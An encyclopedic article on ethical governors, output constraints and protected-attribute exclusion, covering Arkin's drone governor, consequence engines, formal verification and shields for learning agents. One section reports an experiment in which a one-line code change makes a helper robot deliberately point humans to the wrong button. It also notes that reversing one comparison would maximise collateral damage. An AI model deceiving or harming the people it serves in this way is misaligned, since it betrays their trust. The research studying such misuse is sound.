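# Ethical governors, output constraints and the exclusion of protected attributes in machine learning

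## Bias as deviation from a standard, and the points where designers add it

Ethical governors, output constraints and the exclusion of protected attributes are ways of making a machine learning system follow a moral, legal or social rule that its data and objective alone would not lead it to follow. An ethical governor is a separate component between a decision-making system and its actuators, the parts through which the system affects the world. It lets through only the actions that its rules permit. Output constraint is a wider term for any rule that blocks, replaces or adjusts a learned model's output before it takes effect, such as a filter that stops a chatbot from giving out bomb recipes or an adjustment that evens out a bank's loan approvals between men and women. Designers can also withhold protected attributes from the model's inputs. These are characteristics, such as race, sex,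 religion or disability, that law or morality restricts as a basis for decisions.

These methods enforce norms, which are rules about what is obligatory, forbidden or permitted, whether they come from a statute or a company's own policy. Enforcing a norm usually makes the system act differently than it otherwise would, which makes it biased in an old, neutral sense of the word.

### What a learned model is

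*Algorithmic bias* (Fazelpour and Danks, 2021) distinguishes the dataset D, the learning algorithm L, and the learned model M that results when a data scientist applies L to D. Its running example is a university that wants to predict which students will succeed. D holds past students' records and outcomes, L searches for a function that predicts the outcome from the record, and M is the function it finds. Given a new student's record, M returns a score.

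The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* divides scores into binary ones, which are a yes or a no, and continuous ones, which are numbers, such as a likelihood between 0 and 1. Other models return text or an action, such as a turn of the steering wheel.

A designer can constrain the decisions based on a model's scores without changing the scores. COMPAS, a tool that US courts use when deciding whether to hold a defendant before trial, gives each defendant a risk score from 1 to 10, but someone still has to choose which scores lead to detention.

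Models of this kind partly mirror the statistics of their data, whatever their cause. If racism at the university held some students back, M will predict that similar students will do badly. But the data alone do not determine M, because many functions fit any finite dataset. L therefore needs a built-in preference among them. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell called this preference an inductive bias and argued in 1980 that a learning algorithm without one could not generalise to new cases. *Varieties of Bias* (Johnson, 2024) compares inductive bias to the human visual system's assumption that light comes from above, which makes a shaded circle on a flat page look like a bump or a dent.

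### The neutral sense of "bias"

*Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (Danks and London, 2017) gives the definition that best fits deliberate constraints: bias "simply refers to deviation from a standard". An estimate is statistically biased if it departs from the true population value, and a judgment is morally biased if it departs from a moral norm. Departures from legal and social standards are biases in the same sense.

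The same thing can therefore be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. In the US employment figures that Danks and London cite, women made up 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both professions are statistically biased relative to the population. Whether either is morally biased depends on what the right distribution would be and how the actual one came about, which the percentages don't show. So a claim that a model "is biased" is incomplete until the speaker names the standard.

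The use of "bias" to mean deviation from a standard is older than its use as an accusation. The Combatting Bias project traces the English word to the 1570s, when players of boules used it for balls with extra weight on one side, which curve as they roll. Antony (2022) gives the example of a coin bent to land more often on one face, which is biased although nothing is wrong with it.

Not everyone accepts the neutral sense. Abeba Birhane's 2026 entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines algorithmic bias as prejudicial, discriminatory, unjust, inaccurate or otherwise disparate performance, which is probably closer to what most people mean. In *Comments on Kelly* (2025), Berker doubts that "bias" has a non-pejorative sense at all. Thomas Kelly, the philosopher whose book Berker was discussing, defends non-evaluative uses of the word in his reply, *In Defense of Bias* (2025).

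In *AI biases as asymmetries*, Waters and Honenberger (2025) agree that many biases are harmless but find "deviation from a standard" too broad a definition, since any crime deviates from the standard of legal behaviour, yet a crime such as burglary is not a bias. Fazelpour and Danks require the deviation to be systematic, which excludes a one-off burglary but is still too broad. The reviewer of Kelly's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of a basketball referee who always blames the attacker for collisions that are the defender's fault, and does so equally often to both teams. This referee errs systematically but favours neither team. Waters and Honenberger adopt Kelly's idea that bias is the violation of a symmetry standard, roughly a failure to treat like cases alike. On that account, the referee is incompetent but not biased.

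The symmetry definition seems to fit ordinary language better, but it is awkward for deliberate constraints. A model without access to sex treats a man and a woman with otherwise identical records alike. Withholding the attribute therefore restores one symmetry, and any asymmetry has to lie elsewhere, perhaps in predictions that become less accurate for one group than for the other. Danks and London's definition is simpler to apply here, because the model now deviates from a statistical standard if sex carried relevant information. Their definition leaves open which standard should be the baseline, and Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, objects that most definitions in the field implicitly use the decision-maker's profit.

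### Five sources, two of them often deliberate

Danks and London sort algorithmic biases by where they enter the system. The most familiar source is training data. A self-driving car meant for the whole United States but trained only on data from Pittsburgh will learn Pittsburgh's driving customs, which makes it biased relative to the country but not relative to Pittsburgh. Such a skew is usually accidental, but designers can also introduce one deliberately. Someone building a model to allocate healthcare might train it on the distribution of care that ought to exist rather than the one that does, accepting a statistical bias to avoid a moral one.

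Algorithmic focus is the choice of which information the model uses. If the law bars an informative variable, a model that uses it deviates from the legal standard and a model that ignores it deviates from the statistical standard, so either option introduces a bias. *Algorithmic Bias and the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a 2018 primer from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), adds that designers often have no real choice in practice, because the system has to comply with the law. They usually drop the variable, on the theory that a model is fair if protected attributes are not among its inputs, which is known as fairness through unawareness. This rarely works as hoped, because other variables carry much of the same information and act as proxies.

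Even the principle is unclear in some cases. Danks and London describe a trait T that is hard to measure but correlates with gender. T predicts job performance, and an employer could use it without objection. Danks and London have no definite answer to whether the employer may use gender as a proxy for T in its model. On one view the employer would still be judging people by a morally irrelevant category, and on another it would only be using the best available measurement of T.

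Designers most often add bias on purpose in algorithmic processing, the way the algorithm transforms its data. Statisticians routinely use estimators that are slightly off on average, because such estimators can vary much less from one small sample to the next. Many learning algorithms also have settings that smooth their results so that the model does not fit noise. Danks and London think that many, perhaps most, processing biases are deliberate.

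They put ethical governors in the same category. Their example, which draws on the roboticist Ronald Arkin's work, is an autonomous weapon with a regulator that stops it from firing at perceived enemy combatants near a UNESCO-protected historical site. The regulator makes the weapon's decisions deviate from what a neutral algorithm might have done, and this may harm the mission. But the decisions are unbiased relative to the norm that protects the site.

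The remaining two sources of bias lie in how people use a system. Transfer context bias appears when someone deploys a system outside the setting it was built for, such as an American self-driving car in Britain, where traffic keeps to the left. A subtler case is an algorithm designed around a research hospital's resources and then used in a rural clinic. Interpretation bias appears when the user misreads the output. UNIDIR's example is a monitoring system that treats a measure of uncertainty about someone's identity as the probability that the person is a terrorist. There seems to be no good reason to introduce either bias on purpose, whereas withholding information and altering outputs are standard engineering practice.

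Since biases are deviations in some direction, one can offset another. A designer who knows how the training data are skewed can build the opposite skew into the processing, and the whole system may then be statistically unbiased even though neither part is. But UNIDIR points out that weapons developers rarely know the full extent of the mismatch between their data and the battlefield.

### The price of a constraint

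Most output constraints share a simple form. Let $A$ be the set of actions open to a system and let $U(a)$ be the utility that the system assigns to action $a$. Without a constraint, the system picks

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in A} U(a).$$

A norm rules out some actions and leaves a smaller set $P \subseteq A$ of permitted ones. The constrained system picks the best of those:

$$a_P = \arg\max_{a \in P} U(a).$$

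The constraint lowers $U$ by $U(a^*) - U(a_P)$. This amount is never negative, because the unconstrained system could also choose any permitted action.

To take invented numbers, suppose the weapon near the historical site has three options:

| Action | Utility | Permitted near the site? |
|---|---|---|
| Fire now | 10 | No |
| Wait until the target moves away | 7 | Yes |
| Withdraw | 2 | Yes |

The unconstrained weapon fires and scores 10, while the constrained weapon waits and scores 7, a loss of 3. If the rule had forbidden only withdrawal, there would have been no loss, because the weapon would have fired anyway. A second rule against waiting in the area would leave withdrawal as the only option and increase the loss to 8. Adding rules can increase the loss or leave it unchanged, but cannot reduce it.

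The formula assumes that, after a veto, the system chooses the best action still permitted. A cruder governor might veto the shot and fall back on a fixed default, such as withdrawal, and would then lose 8 when the rule required a loss of only 3. If no action is permitted, the formula gives no result, and the designer must specify what the system does.

Fairness rules have the same structure, except that the choice is among whole decision rules, because equal approval rates are a property of all the decisions together, not of any single approval. *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2022) describes the problem as maximising utility "subject to some fairness constraint".

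Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, estimated how a fairness constraint on pretrial detention would affect public safety, using records of 3,377 defendants from Broward County, Florida. Their utility function counts the violent crimes a decision rule prevents and subtracts a fixed amount for each person detained. They held the share of defendants detained at 30% and compared the best rule for public safety with the best rule that detains black and white defendants at equal rates. Violent crime by released defendants was an estimated 9% higher under the equal-rates rule.

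Like any estimate of the utility lost to a constraint, that one is only as good as its measure of utility. The Broward County data use arrests for violent crime as a proxy for the crimes themselves. A constraint can't raise utility as the system estimates it, but it can raise actual utility. If the weapon has mistaken tourists for combatants, firing might have an actual utility of −50 and waiting 0. A rule that prevents it from firing would then raise utility by 50, even though the system estimated that the rule would lower it by 3.

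Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, proved that something similar can happen with fairness constraints. Suppose the best possible classifier would accept 90 applicants from a disadvantaged group, of whom 60 would succeed and 30 would fail. If two thirds of the successes are missing from the training data, 20 successes remain against 30 failures, and a learner that minimises its errors on those data will reject everyone in the group. The constraint known as equal opportunity requires the model to accept the same proportion of the people who would succeed in each group. A model that rejects the whole disadvantaged group must then also reject every applicant in the advantaged group who would succeed, which produces many errors if that group is large. Under Blum and Stangl's conditions, the rule that satisfies the constraint with the fewest errors on the training data is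 the best classifier for the true population.

The constraint appears to reduce accuracy when tested on the skewed data, but it improves accuracy on the true population. This result depends on fairly strong conditions: both groups must have the same true success rate, the labels can't be too noisy, and the proof assumes unlimited data. Still, it shows that an apparent loss of accuracy may come partly from bad measurement.

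### Where a constraint can go

Designers can impose a norm at several points between the raw data and the system's final action. They can also write it into the objective that the learning algorithm optimises, which affects the whole model.

Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, studied which combinations of utility and group fairness are attainable in yes-or-no decisions, considering every possible decision rule, including rules that treat groups differently. The best attainable combinations depend on the population, the utilities and the chosen measure of fairness, but not on whether the designer intervenes before, during or after training. Actual methods may fall short of that limit, and withholding an attribute can make some rules impossible to use. However, Wilms and Heitz also give an example in which a model without access to the protected attribute produced different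 cut-offs for different groups.

| Place | What the designer changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The records from which the model learns | Training a healthcare model on the distribution of care that ought to exist |
| Inputs | The variables that the model receives | Leaving sex out of a hiring model |
| Internal representation | The information that a network carries between input and output | Erasing traces of race from the numbers that a network computes about a person |
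| Output | The score, decision or text | Setting a different loan cut-off for each group, or blocking a chatbot's reply |
| Action | The command on its way to the actuator | Stopping a weapon from firing near a protected site |

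## Governors for robots that veto or replace an action

Ronald Arkin and his colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology built a prototype ethical governor for armed drones in 2009, with funding from the US Army. Dennis and Fisher write in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) that researchers generally credit it as the first implementation of ethical reasoning in a machine. Arkin took the name from James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine running within set limits. Because Arkin's governor is a separate component, an engineer could in principle add it to an existing robot.

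### From a proposed shot to a permitted one

The process starts when the controller proposes a lethal action, such as firing a missile at a convoy. Call the proposed action $\rho$. In its simplest form, the governor is a function $g$ that either passes the action on or replaces it with the null action, $\varnothing$:

$$g(\rho)=\begin{cases}\rho & \text{if } \rho \text{ is permissible}\\ \varnothing & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

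To determine whether $\rho$ is permissible, the governor first collects evidence. An evidence generator turns data from the robot's sensors, the mission's parameters and outside intelligence into logical assertions, such as "the target is near a medical facility". It posts these on a "blackboard", a shared store that the rest of the governor can read, and recomputes them every time the controller proposes a lethal action. The robot's perception system is supposed to classify each target, for example as a combatant or noncombatant, with a degree of certainty. Mission planners decide beforehand how much certainty an attack requires.

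The governor keeps its rules in two databases. One contains prohibitions from the laws of war, which rarely change. The other contains prohibitions and obligations from the rules of engagement, the orders for a particular mission that specify when a force may or must fire. Each rule has a type, an origin, a description in English, a switch that turns it on or off, and a logical condition. For example, the rule protecting cultural property applies if the robot has identified the target and the target is near a cultural landmark.

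The design mentions deontic logic, the formal logic of obligation, prohibition and permission, but the prototype used ordinary logic. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner explain in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* that the laws of war and the rules of engagement are fairly explicit about what they require and forbid. They expected deontic logic to be more useful in healthcare or in closer relationships between people and robots.

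A constraint interpreter then compares the rules with the blackboard. Let $E$ be the evidence, $F$ the active prohibitions and $O$ the active obligations, and let a rule be true when its condition holds. If the robot has identified the target with enough certainty, the lethal action survives this stage only if

$$\Big(\bigwedge_{f\in F}\neg f(E)\Big)\;\wedge\;\Big(\bigvee_{o\in O}o(E)\Big).$$

The robot may fire only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation requires the shot. A single prohibition therefore blocks a shot regardless of how many obligations favour it. Without an obligation, the shot is blocked even if no rule forbids it.

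Because of this asymmetry, forgetting a prohibition is much worse than forgetting an obligation. A robot with an empty list of obligations would never fire, so a forgotten obligation results in a missed attack. With an empty list of prohibitions, the robot could fire whenever an obligation applied, subject only to a later check on collateral damage, and a forgotten prohibition could therefore lead to civilian deaths.

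When a shot fails the test, the interpreter sends a message to the permitter, which controls access to the actuators and replaces the shot with a nonlethal action. In the prototype, the drone resumed its mission. The governor also reports which rule blocked the shot to the robot's planning system, so that the robot or a human commander can look for another plan. If a previously identified target has surrendered or is wounded, the algorithm reclassifies the person as a noncombatant and sends friendly forces a request to take the person prisoner.

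A shot that passes the test goes on to the collateral damage estimator, where the governor can replace it with a less harmful one. The estimator starts with the most effective weapon and searches through the release positions that would destroy the target. It discards any position that violates a prohibition and keeps the one with the least expected damage. If the expected damage is still too high, it tries a less effective weapon, and it blocks the attack if none of the available weapons is acceptable.

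How much damage is too much depends on the target's military necessity, a number from 1 to 5 that a human assigns. The prototype used this table:

| Military necessity | No collateral damage | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 2 | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 3 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
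| 4 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 5 (highest) | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

The search for the least harmful position reflects the principle of double intention, which Arkin takes from the political philosopher Michael Walzer. The older principle of double effect excuses civilian deaths that an attacker foresees but doesn't intend, provided they are proportionate. Double intention also requires the attacker to try to reduce them. But the collateral damage the table allows depends heavily on the necessity number a person assigns to the target. For a target with a necessity of 5, the governor permits high collateral damage as long as no prohibition applies.

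### Two simulated missions

Arkin's group demonstrated the governor in MissionLab, a robot simulator. A simulated drone with four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound GBU-12 bombs flew a hunter-killer mission over two "kill zones", the areas where it was allowed to attack. The group set the controller to attack every enemy target it identified, so any restraint had to come from the governor.

In the first scenario, the drone finds a group of enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery inside a kill zone. The controller proposes an attack. The evidence generator posts assertions that the target is identified, is in the kill zone, is a group of soldiers and is near a cultural landmark. The prototype counts a cemetery as a cultural landmark, so the last assertion triggers the prohibition on attacking cultural property. The permitter suppresses the attack, and the planning system receives the reason.

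The second scenario puts an enemy convoy between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a parked taxi. The obligation "Enemy convoys must be engaged" applies to the convoy and no prohibition does, so the collateral damage estimator searches for an acceptable release position. It rejects positions from which a GBU-12 would damage the hospital, because a prohibition protects hospitals. It also rejects positions that would damage the apartment building, because the convoy isn't important enough to justify that many casualties. The governor approves a position that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi. It found no position that eliminates the risk to noncombatants, and the convoy's military necessity allows limited collateral damage.

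The two scenarios were simulations, and Arkin's group made up the damage table and the weapons' effects for the demonstration. For instance, they gave the GBU-12 90% effectiveness against a small convoy and assumed it endangered noncombatants within 2,000 feet, compared with 20% and 20 feet for the Hellfire. The scenarios illustrate how the algorithm works but can't be used to estimate its error rate. Winfield, Michael and colleagues note in *Machine Ethics* that Arkin's governor was not tested on real robots, and Arkin said in 2017 that his group never intended to field it.

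### Whether the robot can identify its targets

The scenarios also gave the governor correct information about its targets. In the field, its decisions would depend on the perception system. If that system labels a farmer as a combatant, the rule against attacking civilians won't apply, but an obligation to attack combatants might. Arkin's group called accurate identification a major assumption of the research, and conceded in 2012 that it was beyond the state of the art in most situations.

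Even an accurate classifier can be dangerous where combatants are rare. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a drone observes 1,000 people, of whom 100 are combatants. Its software correctly identifies 90% of the combatants but mislabels 2% of the civilians as combatants. It will flag 90 combatants and 18 civilians as potential targets, so one in six potential targets is a civilian. If only 10 of the 1,000 people are combatants, the same software will flag 9 combatants and about 20 civilians, so most potential targets will be civilians. A certainty threshold solves this problem only if the software's certainty estimates account for how rare combatants are in that place.

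Arkin's restrictions on when to use such weapons partly address this. In an interview with Weng (2017), in *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, he recommended them for intense wars between states and not for counterinsurgency. Arkin, in *Counterpoint*, limits them to specialised missions, such as clearing rooms, countering snipers or guarding a perimeter in a demilitarised zone. He calls this "bounded morality", meaning that the robot only has to meet moral standards in the situations it was designed for. His group also kept machine learning out of the military governor, for fear that a robot would start to generalise about targets in the field. (Researchers who want to constrain agents that do learn use other devices, such as shields, which remove forbidden actions from the agent's options.)

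The philosopher Robert Sparrow, a critic of autonomous weapons, reaches a fairly similar view of identification in *Robots and respect*. He thinks that using such weapons against insurgents, or against infantry in cities, is unlikely to be ethical for the foreseeable future. But he finds that the criticisms he reviews don't show that the weapons are inherently unable to tell combatants from civilians. In *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, Sparrow considers weapons that can't reliably recognise surrender. Arkin's algorithm has a branch for targets who surrender, but that branch depends on the robot having already recognised the surrender.

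Even a robot with perfect perception would have difficulty applying the rules. Schieman, in *LAWS and the Law*, lists three difficulties: the rules are of different kinds, their terms vary in meaning, and applying them requires "global reasoning". One term that varies in meaning is "near" in the rule about cultural property. A target must not be "near" a landmark, and someone has to decide what distance counts as near. I think the governor's designers would acknowledge these difficulties, since Arkin told Weng that nobody could yet capture all the laws of war, let alone all of human morality.

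### Arkin's case and Matthias's objection

Arkin's argument for the governor starts from how people behave in war. He calls the present level of civilian casualties utterly unacceptable, says he doesn't favour lethal autonomous weapons, and hopes nobody will ever need them. But if armies do use them, he wants the weapons to obey the laws of war. He hypothesizes that they could eventually act more humanely than soldiers. Computers process information faster than people, robots can carry a wider range of sensors, and a networked robot could draw on far more vantage points. The governor would also evaluate more alternatives before firing than a typical soldier might.

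In *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, the philosopher Andreas Matthias (2011) rejects the whole concept of an ethical governor. He argues that the comparison with Watt's governor is dangerously misleading because it hides a conflict of interest. The owner of a steam engine wants its speed controlled, whereas an army wants to win and an ethical governor sometimes stops it from doing what would help. Matthias concludes that the people who design and operate the robot can't be relied on to control it effectively. He also objects to treating morality as the correction of deviations from a reference action, which leaves out conscience and dissent, and he accuses Arkin of confusing laws, rules of just war, rules of engagement and moral rules.

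In a 2012 interview with Reisener and Lehr, *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden*, Matthias discusses the rules of engagement for the Kosovo conflict, which Arkin's book quotes. One rule protects civilians and civilian objects from attack, while another, as Matthias reads it, makes any aircraft in enemy airspace, including civilian aircraft, a legitimate target. He infers that such rules are too contradictory to guide a machine. Military officials also write them in secret, and neither the public nor the enemy can inspect the code that is supposed to implement them. Matthias would want independent outsiders to design the moral software, under democratic control.

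The contradiction in the Kosovo rules is a less serious problem than Matthias suggests, because a prohibition always overrides an obligation in Arkin's algorithm. A drone that recognised an airliner as civilian would not fire at it, even if the other rule required it to.

The conflict of interest is harder to answer, because the governor does not constrain the army that owns the robot. Operators can switch off individual rules, although changes to the laws of war in the governor's memory require permission from two people. Arkin told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that one operator could also stop the robot from firing with a "don't shoot" button, and that two people together could make it fire after it had refused. The robot would first explain why it had refused, which makes it harder to break a rule by accident.

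Matthias points to soldiers who saved lives by refusing orders under the Third Reich and during the Arab Spring. An ethical governor can also refuse an order, but only for reasons its designers listed.

### Scoring a weapon's readiness

If armies build such weapons, the weapons will need testing. Arkin, Wagner and colleagues propose "autonomy readiness levels" for this purpose in *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The paper is undated, but the number of its funding contract belongs to the US fiscal year 2025, so it dates from October 2024 at the earliest.

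A readiness level consists of a number for legality and an optional letter for ethics beyond the law. A 0 means the proposed use is illegal, and a 1 means it meets the legal minimum as a military lawyer defines it. Higher numbers stand for percentage improvements over that minimum. An A indicates that the weapon follows the principle of double intention, a B that it acts honourably, a C that it addresses the justice of the war, and a D that it can help a soldier with hard choices, such as how to respond to an armed child. The weapon receives a separate score for each of the Pentagon's five principles of responsible AI: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable.

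To score a weapon, the evaluators break down the claim that it acts ethically into smaller and smaller claims until they reach ones they can check against evidence. They rate the ethical difficulty of the mission and the capabilities of the weapon in advance, then run many variants of the mission in simulation to see what the weapon does. The paper uses the convoy between the hospital, the apartment building and the taxi as an example, but doesn't score any weapon. It is also unclear what a weapon would have to do to be, say, 20% better than legal.

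The research was funded by ASIMOV, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to measure whether autonomous weapons can follow human ethical norms. DARPA asked for proposals in January 2024 in *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024). In December 2024, DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts, including one with the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, where two of the paper's authors work. Matthias would presumably not consider them independent outsiders. However, DARPA promised to do the work in public and make the tools available to everyone, and its programme manager admitted that he didn't know whether the goal was possible.

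*COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* (Keller) gives the programme's length as 24 months in two phases. The programme was active in May 2025, when the simulation company Duality AI (2025) announced that it was working with two of the teams. If the 24 months started with DARPA's announcement, they end in December 2026. DARPA's *ASIMOV* page gives no end date and reports no results. The Pentagon is preparing to use more autonomous weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports on plans for a new command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed two months before the memo.

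### A governor for patients and caregivers

Arkin's group later adapted the governor to healthcare. People with Parkinson's disease often lose control of their facial muscles, and a caregiver may misread a blank face as indifference. This can harm their relationship and the patient's care. Jaeeun Shim and Arkin designed a robot that monitors the patient and caregiver together and intervenes when their conversation goes wrong.

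Unlike the military governor, which checks what a robot is about to do, this one monitors a patient and a caregiver. It keeps the division between a module that gathers evidence and a module that applies rules, but takes its rules from occupational therapy guides instead of the laws of war. According to Winfield and colleagues, the robot can detect how loudly the patient is speaking, whether the patient stands up to leave, and whether the caregiver asks the patient to take a medicine. Shim, Arkin and a colleague tried it in four scenarios: "yelling", "quiet", "stay-in-the-room" and "safety-first". In "safety-first", the robot might warn the caregiver that the patient has previously reacted badly to the medicine.

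Arkin told Weng in early 2017 that the group was testing the robot with people aged 50 or older and hoped to move on to Parkinson's patients in the final year of the grant. The robot's errors carry different risks from a weapon's. Failing to notice an insult does little harm by itself, but interrupting too often could embarrass the patient the robot is supposed to protect.

### Consequence engines

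Arkin's military governor mostly responds to harmful actions proposed by a controller. It would do nothing if a person were about to walk into a hole, because the robot's own actions would not be causing the danger. Alan Winfield and his colleagues at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory built a "consequence engine" to deal with such cases. It generates the robot's possible actions, simulates the outcome of each, scores the outcomes and picks the action with the best score.

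The simulation includes the people and other robots nearby, using simple assumptions about where they are going. If $o_i$ is the predicted outcome of action $a_i$, the engine computes a weighted sum

$$S(a_i)=\sum_k w_k\,m_k(o_i).$$

Each $m_k$ measures one feature of the outcome, such as how far a human is from danger, how far the robot is from danger or how close the robot is to its goal. The weights $w_k$ determine how much each feature counts. If the weight on human safety is large enough, the robot will leave its route to intercept a person walking towards a hole, even at some risk to itself.

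Winfield, Christian Blum and Wenguo Liu tried this in 2014 with e-pucks, small wheeled robots, some of which stood in for humans. A robot with a consequence engine could intercept one "human" on its way to danger. In a harder test, two "humans" headed for danger at once. Over 33 runs, the robot saved one of them in 16, both in 3 and neither in 14. It failed in those 14 runs because it kept recalculating and lost time switching between the two.

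### One changed line

Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, used a later version of the engine to show how easily someone could misuse it. They modelled their experiment on the shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball. Two humanoid Nao robots, each 60 cm tall, moved around a small arena with two buttons. One robot played a human who didn't know which button was correct, and the other was an assistant that did.

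About once a second, the assistant compared five actions: doing nothing, going to the left or right button, and pointing to the left or right button. It worked out from the human's direction of movement which button she was approaching, and it assumed that she would follow any advice it gave. For each action $n$, it then predicted where both of them would end up and scored the result for each agent $j$, with $h$ for the human and $e$ for the assistant:

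$$q_{n,j}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(d_{n,j}-0.25)}}.$$

Here $d_{n,j}$ is the agent's final distance in metres from the wrong button. An agent standing at the wrong button gets a score of about 0.08, and one that is a metre away gets almost 1. The assistant carried out the action with the highest total score if the best and worst actions differed by more than 0.2.

The line of code that Vanderelst and Winfield changed was the one that turned the two agents' scores into a total:

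| Robot | Total score $q_n$ | What the assistant did |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | $q_{n,h}$ | Pointed out the correct button when the human headed for the wrong one |
| Competitive | $q_{n,e}$ | Went to the correct button itself, whatever the human did |
| Aggressive | $-q_{n,h}$ | Pointed to the wrong button when the human headed for the correct one |

The aggressive assistant gained nothing from its bad advice and did nothing when the human was already making a mistake. Vanderelst and Winfield show three runs for each type of assistant and each initial choice by the human, or 18 in all. The small number hardly matters, because the change in behaviour is predictable from the change in the code. The experiment is weaker evidence of how people would react, because the "human" was a robot programmed to accept advice. A real player might stop trusting an assistant after losing once.

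Their explanation is that a robot needs to predict what people will do and know what they want in order to help them, and it can use the same knowledge to exploit them. Arkin's collateral damage estimator has a similar weakness. It keeps the release position with the least expected carnage, and reversing that one comparison would make it keep the position with the most.

Vanderelst and Winfield considered a technical defence in which a secure server would authenticate each robot's ethical rules, and the robot would be shut down if the check failed. They thought this was feasible but unlikely to stop a determined designer or hacker. They concluded that preventing misuse is beyond the scope of engineering and requires regulation backed by law, and that without such regulation, ethical robots would make malpractice more likely. Their experiment supports the first conclusion more directly than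 the second. Someone who wants a robot that cheats people can build one without starting from an ethical robot, so the added risk depends on how much work starting from one would save.

### Proving that the rules work

Formal verification can rule out some of these failures. Model checking, a common method, uses software to explore every state that a model of the program can reach and check that a stated property always holds. Testing covers only the cases that someone thought to try.

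Dennis, Fisher and Winfield verified the first consequence engine in 2015. To do so, they had to replace its weighted sum with logical rules that compared how severe each outcome was and whether a human or a robot suffered it. A rule that puts humans first never lets a large gain for the robot outweigh a small risk to a person, which can happen with a weighted sum unless the weights prevent it.

Dennis, Fisher and two colleagues designed another system, ETHAN, to be verifiable from the start. ETHAN chooses between emergency plans for an unmanned aircraft. A planner labels each plan with the principles it would violate, such as "Do not collide with people" or a rule of the air, and ETHAN ranks the plans by how serious the violations are. The team used model checking to prove that ETHAN picks a plan that violates a principle only if every other available plan ranks worse. The proof does not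 cover whether the labels are correct. If the planner fails to detect people on a runway, ETHAN can choose to land there and still satisfy the proven property.

Dennis and Fisher used these systems to work out what machine ethics would require in practice even if philosophers agreed on the right moral theory. An ethical robot usually has several objectives that it can't reduce to one obvious quantity. GenEth, a system by the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson, learns from ethicists' judgments how to weigh such objectives. For example, it might rank an option that is slightly safer for a patient above one that is much better for the patient's privacy. One fairly simple application needed 13 separate regions of cases, which leaves plenty of room for mistakes in stating and programming the rules.

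A governor often has to reason in real time. A committee consulting an ethical adviser can wait for minutes, and the caregiver robot has a few moments, but a robot trying to prevent a collision may have a fraction of a second. The shell-game assistant's one decision per second would be far too slow for a car, which travels about 14 metres in a second at 50 km/h.

Dennis and Fisher also want robots to be proactive, suggesting better actions as well as vetoing bad ones. The first consequence engine evaluated every action on a grid of possible movements. To save time, the second evaluated only a few actions supplied by the underlying controller, so it could never choose a good action that the controller had left out. Being proactive can also mean asking questions before interfering. Dennis and Fisher imagine a home-care robot whose owner smokes. The robot might check whether the owner knows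 the risks and, if so, not interfere.

Their last requirement for the reasoning itself is scrutability, which means that people can find out why the robot acted as it did. Arkin's governor can output the rule that blocked a shot, and GenEth can output the principle behind its preference. A weighted sum produces only a number, although an engineer can still trace how it was calculated.

To meet these demands, Dennis and Fisher propose splitting the governor into modules that separately assess safety, privacy and other concerns, and an "ethical arbiter" that weighs their findings using explicit rules. Each module would use its own methods, since a simulation that predicts collisions is of little use for predicting a threat to someone's autonomy. Engineers could verify the arbiter separately from the perception software, but they would still need another way to establish that the arbiter's evidence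 was true. Dennis and Fisher acknowledge that the architecture alone solves none of the problems they list.

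## Norm-checking layers around reinforcement learning agents

Arkin's military governor only had to check a controller that engineers had programmed. Reinforcement learning agents find their own way of behaving by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a reward, which is just a number. Over many steps it learns a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every state. In Q-learning, a common method, the agent learns to estimate $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward it can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Its policy then picks the action with the highest estimate:

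$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_{a\in A}Q(s,a).$$

A norm affects an agent's choice of action only if it changes the agent's estimates or the set of available actions $A$. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) reviewed research published before January 2024 and found that most of the methods change the reward or the policy. A norm-checking layer changes neither and restricts $A$ from outside the agent.

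### Shielding

A shield removes any action that could violate a formal specification. Designers usually write the specification in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. One of them is $\mathbf{G}$, which means "always". For a delivery robot on a quay, a very small specification would be

$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg\textit{water},$$

or "the robot is never in the water".

A shield sometimes has to intervene before the last step into the water. If the edge of the quay slopes so steeply that a robot standing on it will slide in whatever it does, the shield must keep the robot off the slope, even though standing there doesn't itself violate the specification. The software that builds the shield therefore works backwards. It first marks every state in which the robot is in the water. It then marks every state in which each available action might lead to a marked state,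 and repeats this step until it finds no more. In the remaining states, the shield removes every action that might lead to a marked state. At least one action is always left, because the software would have marked any state without one.

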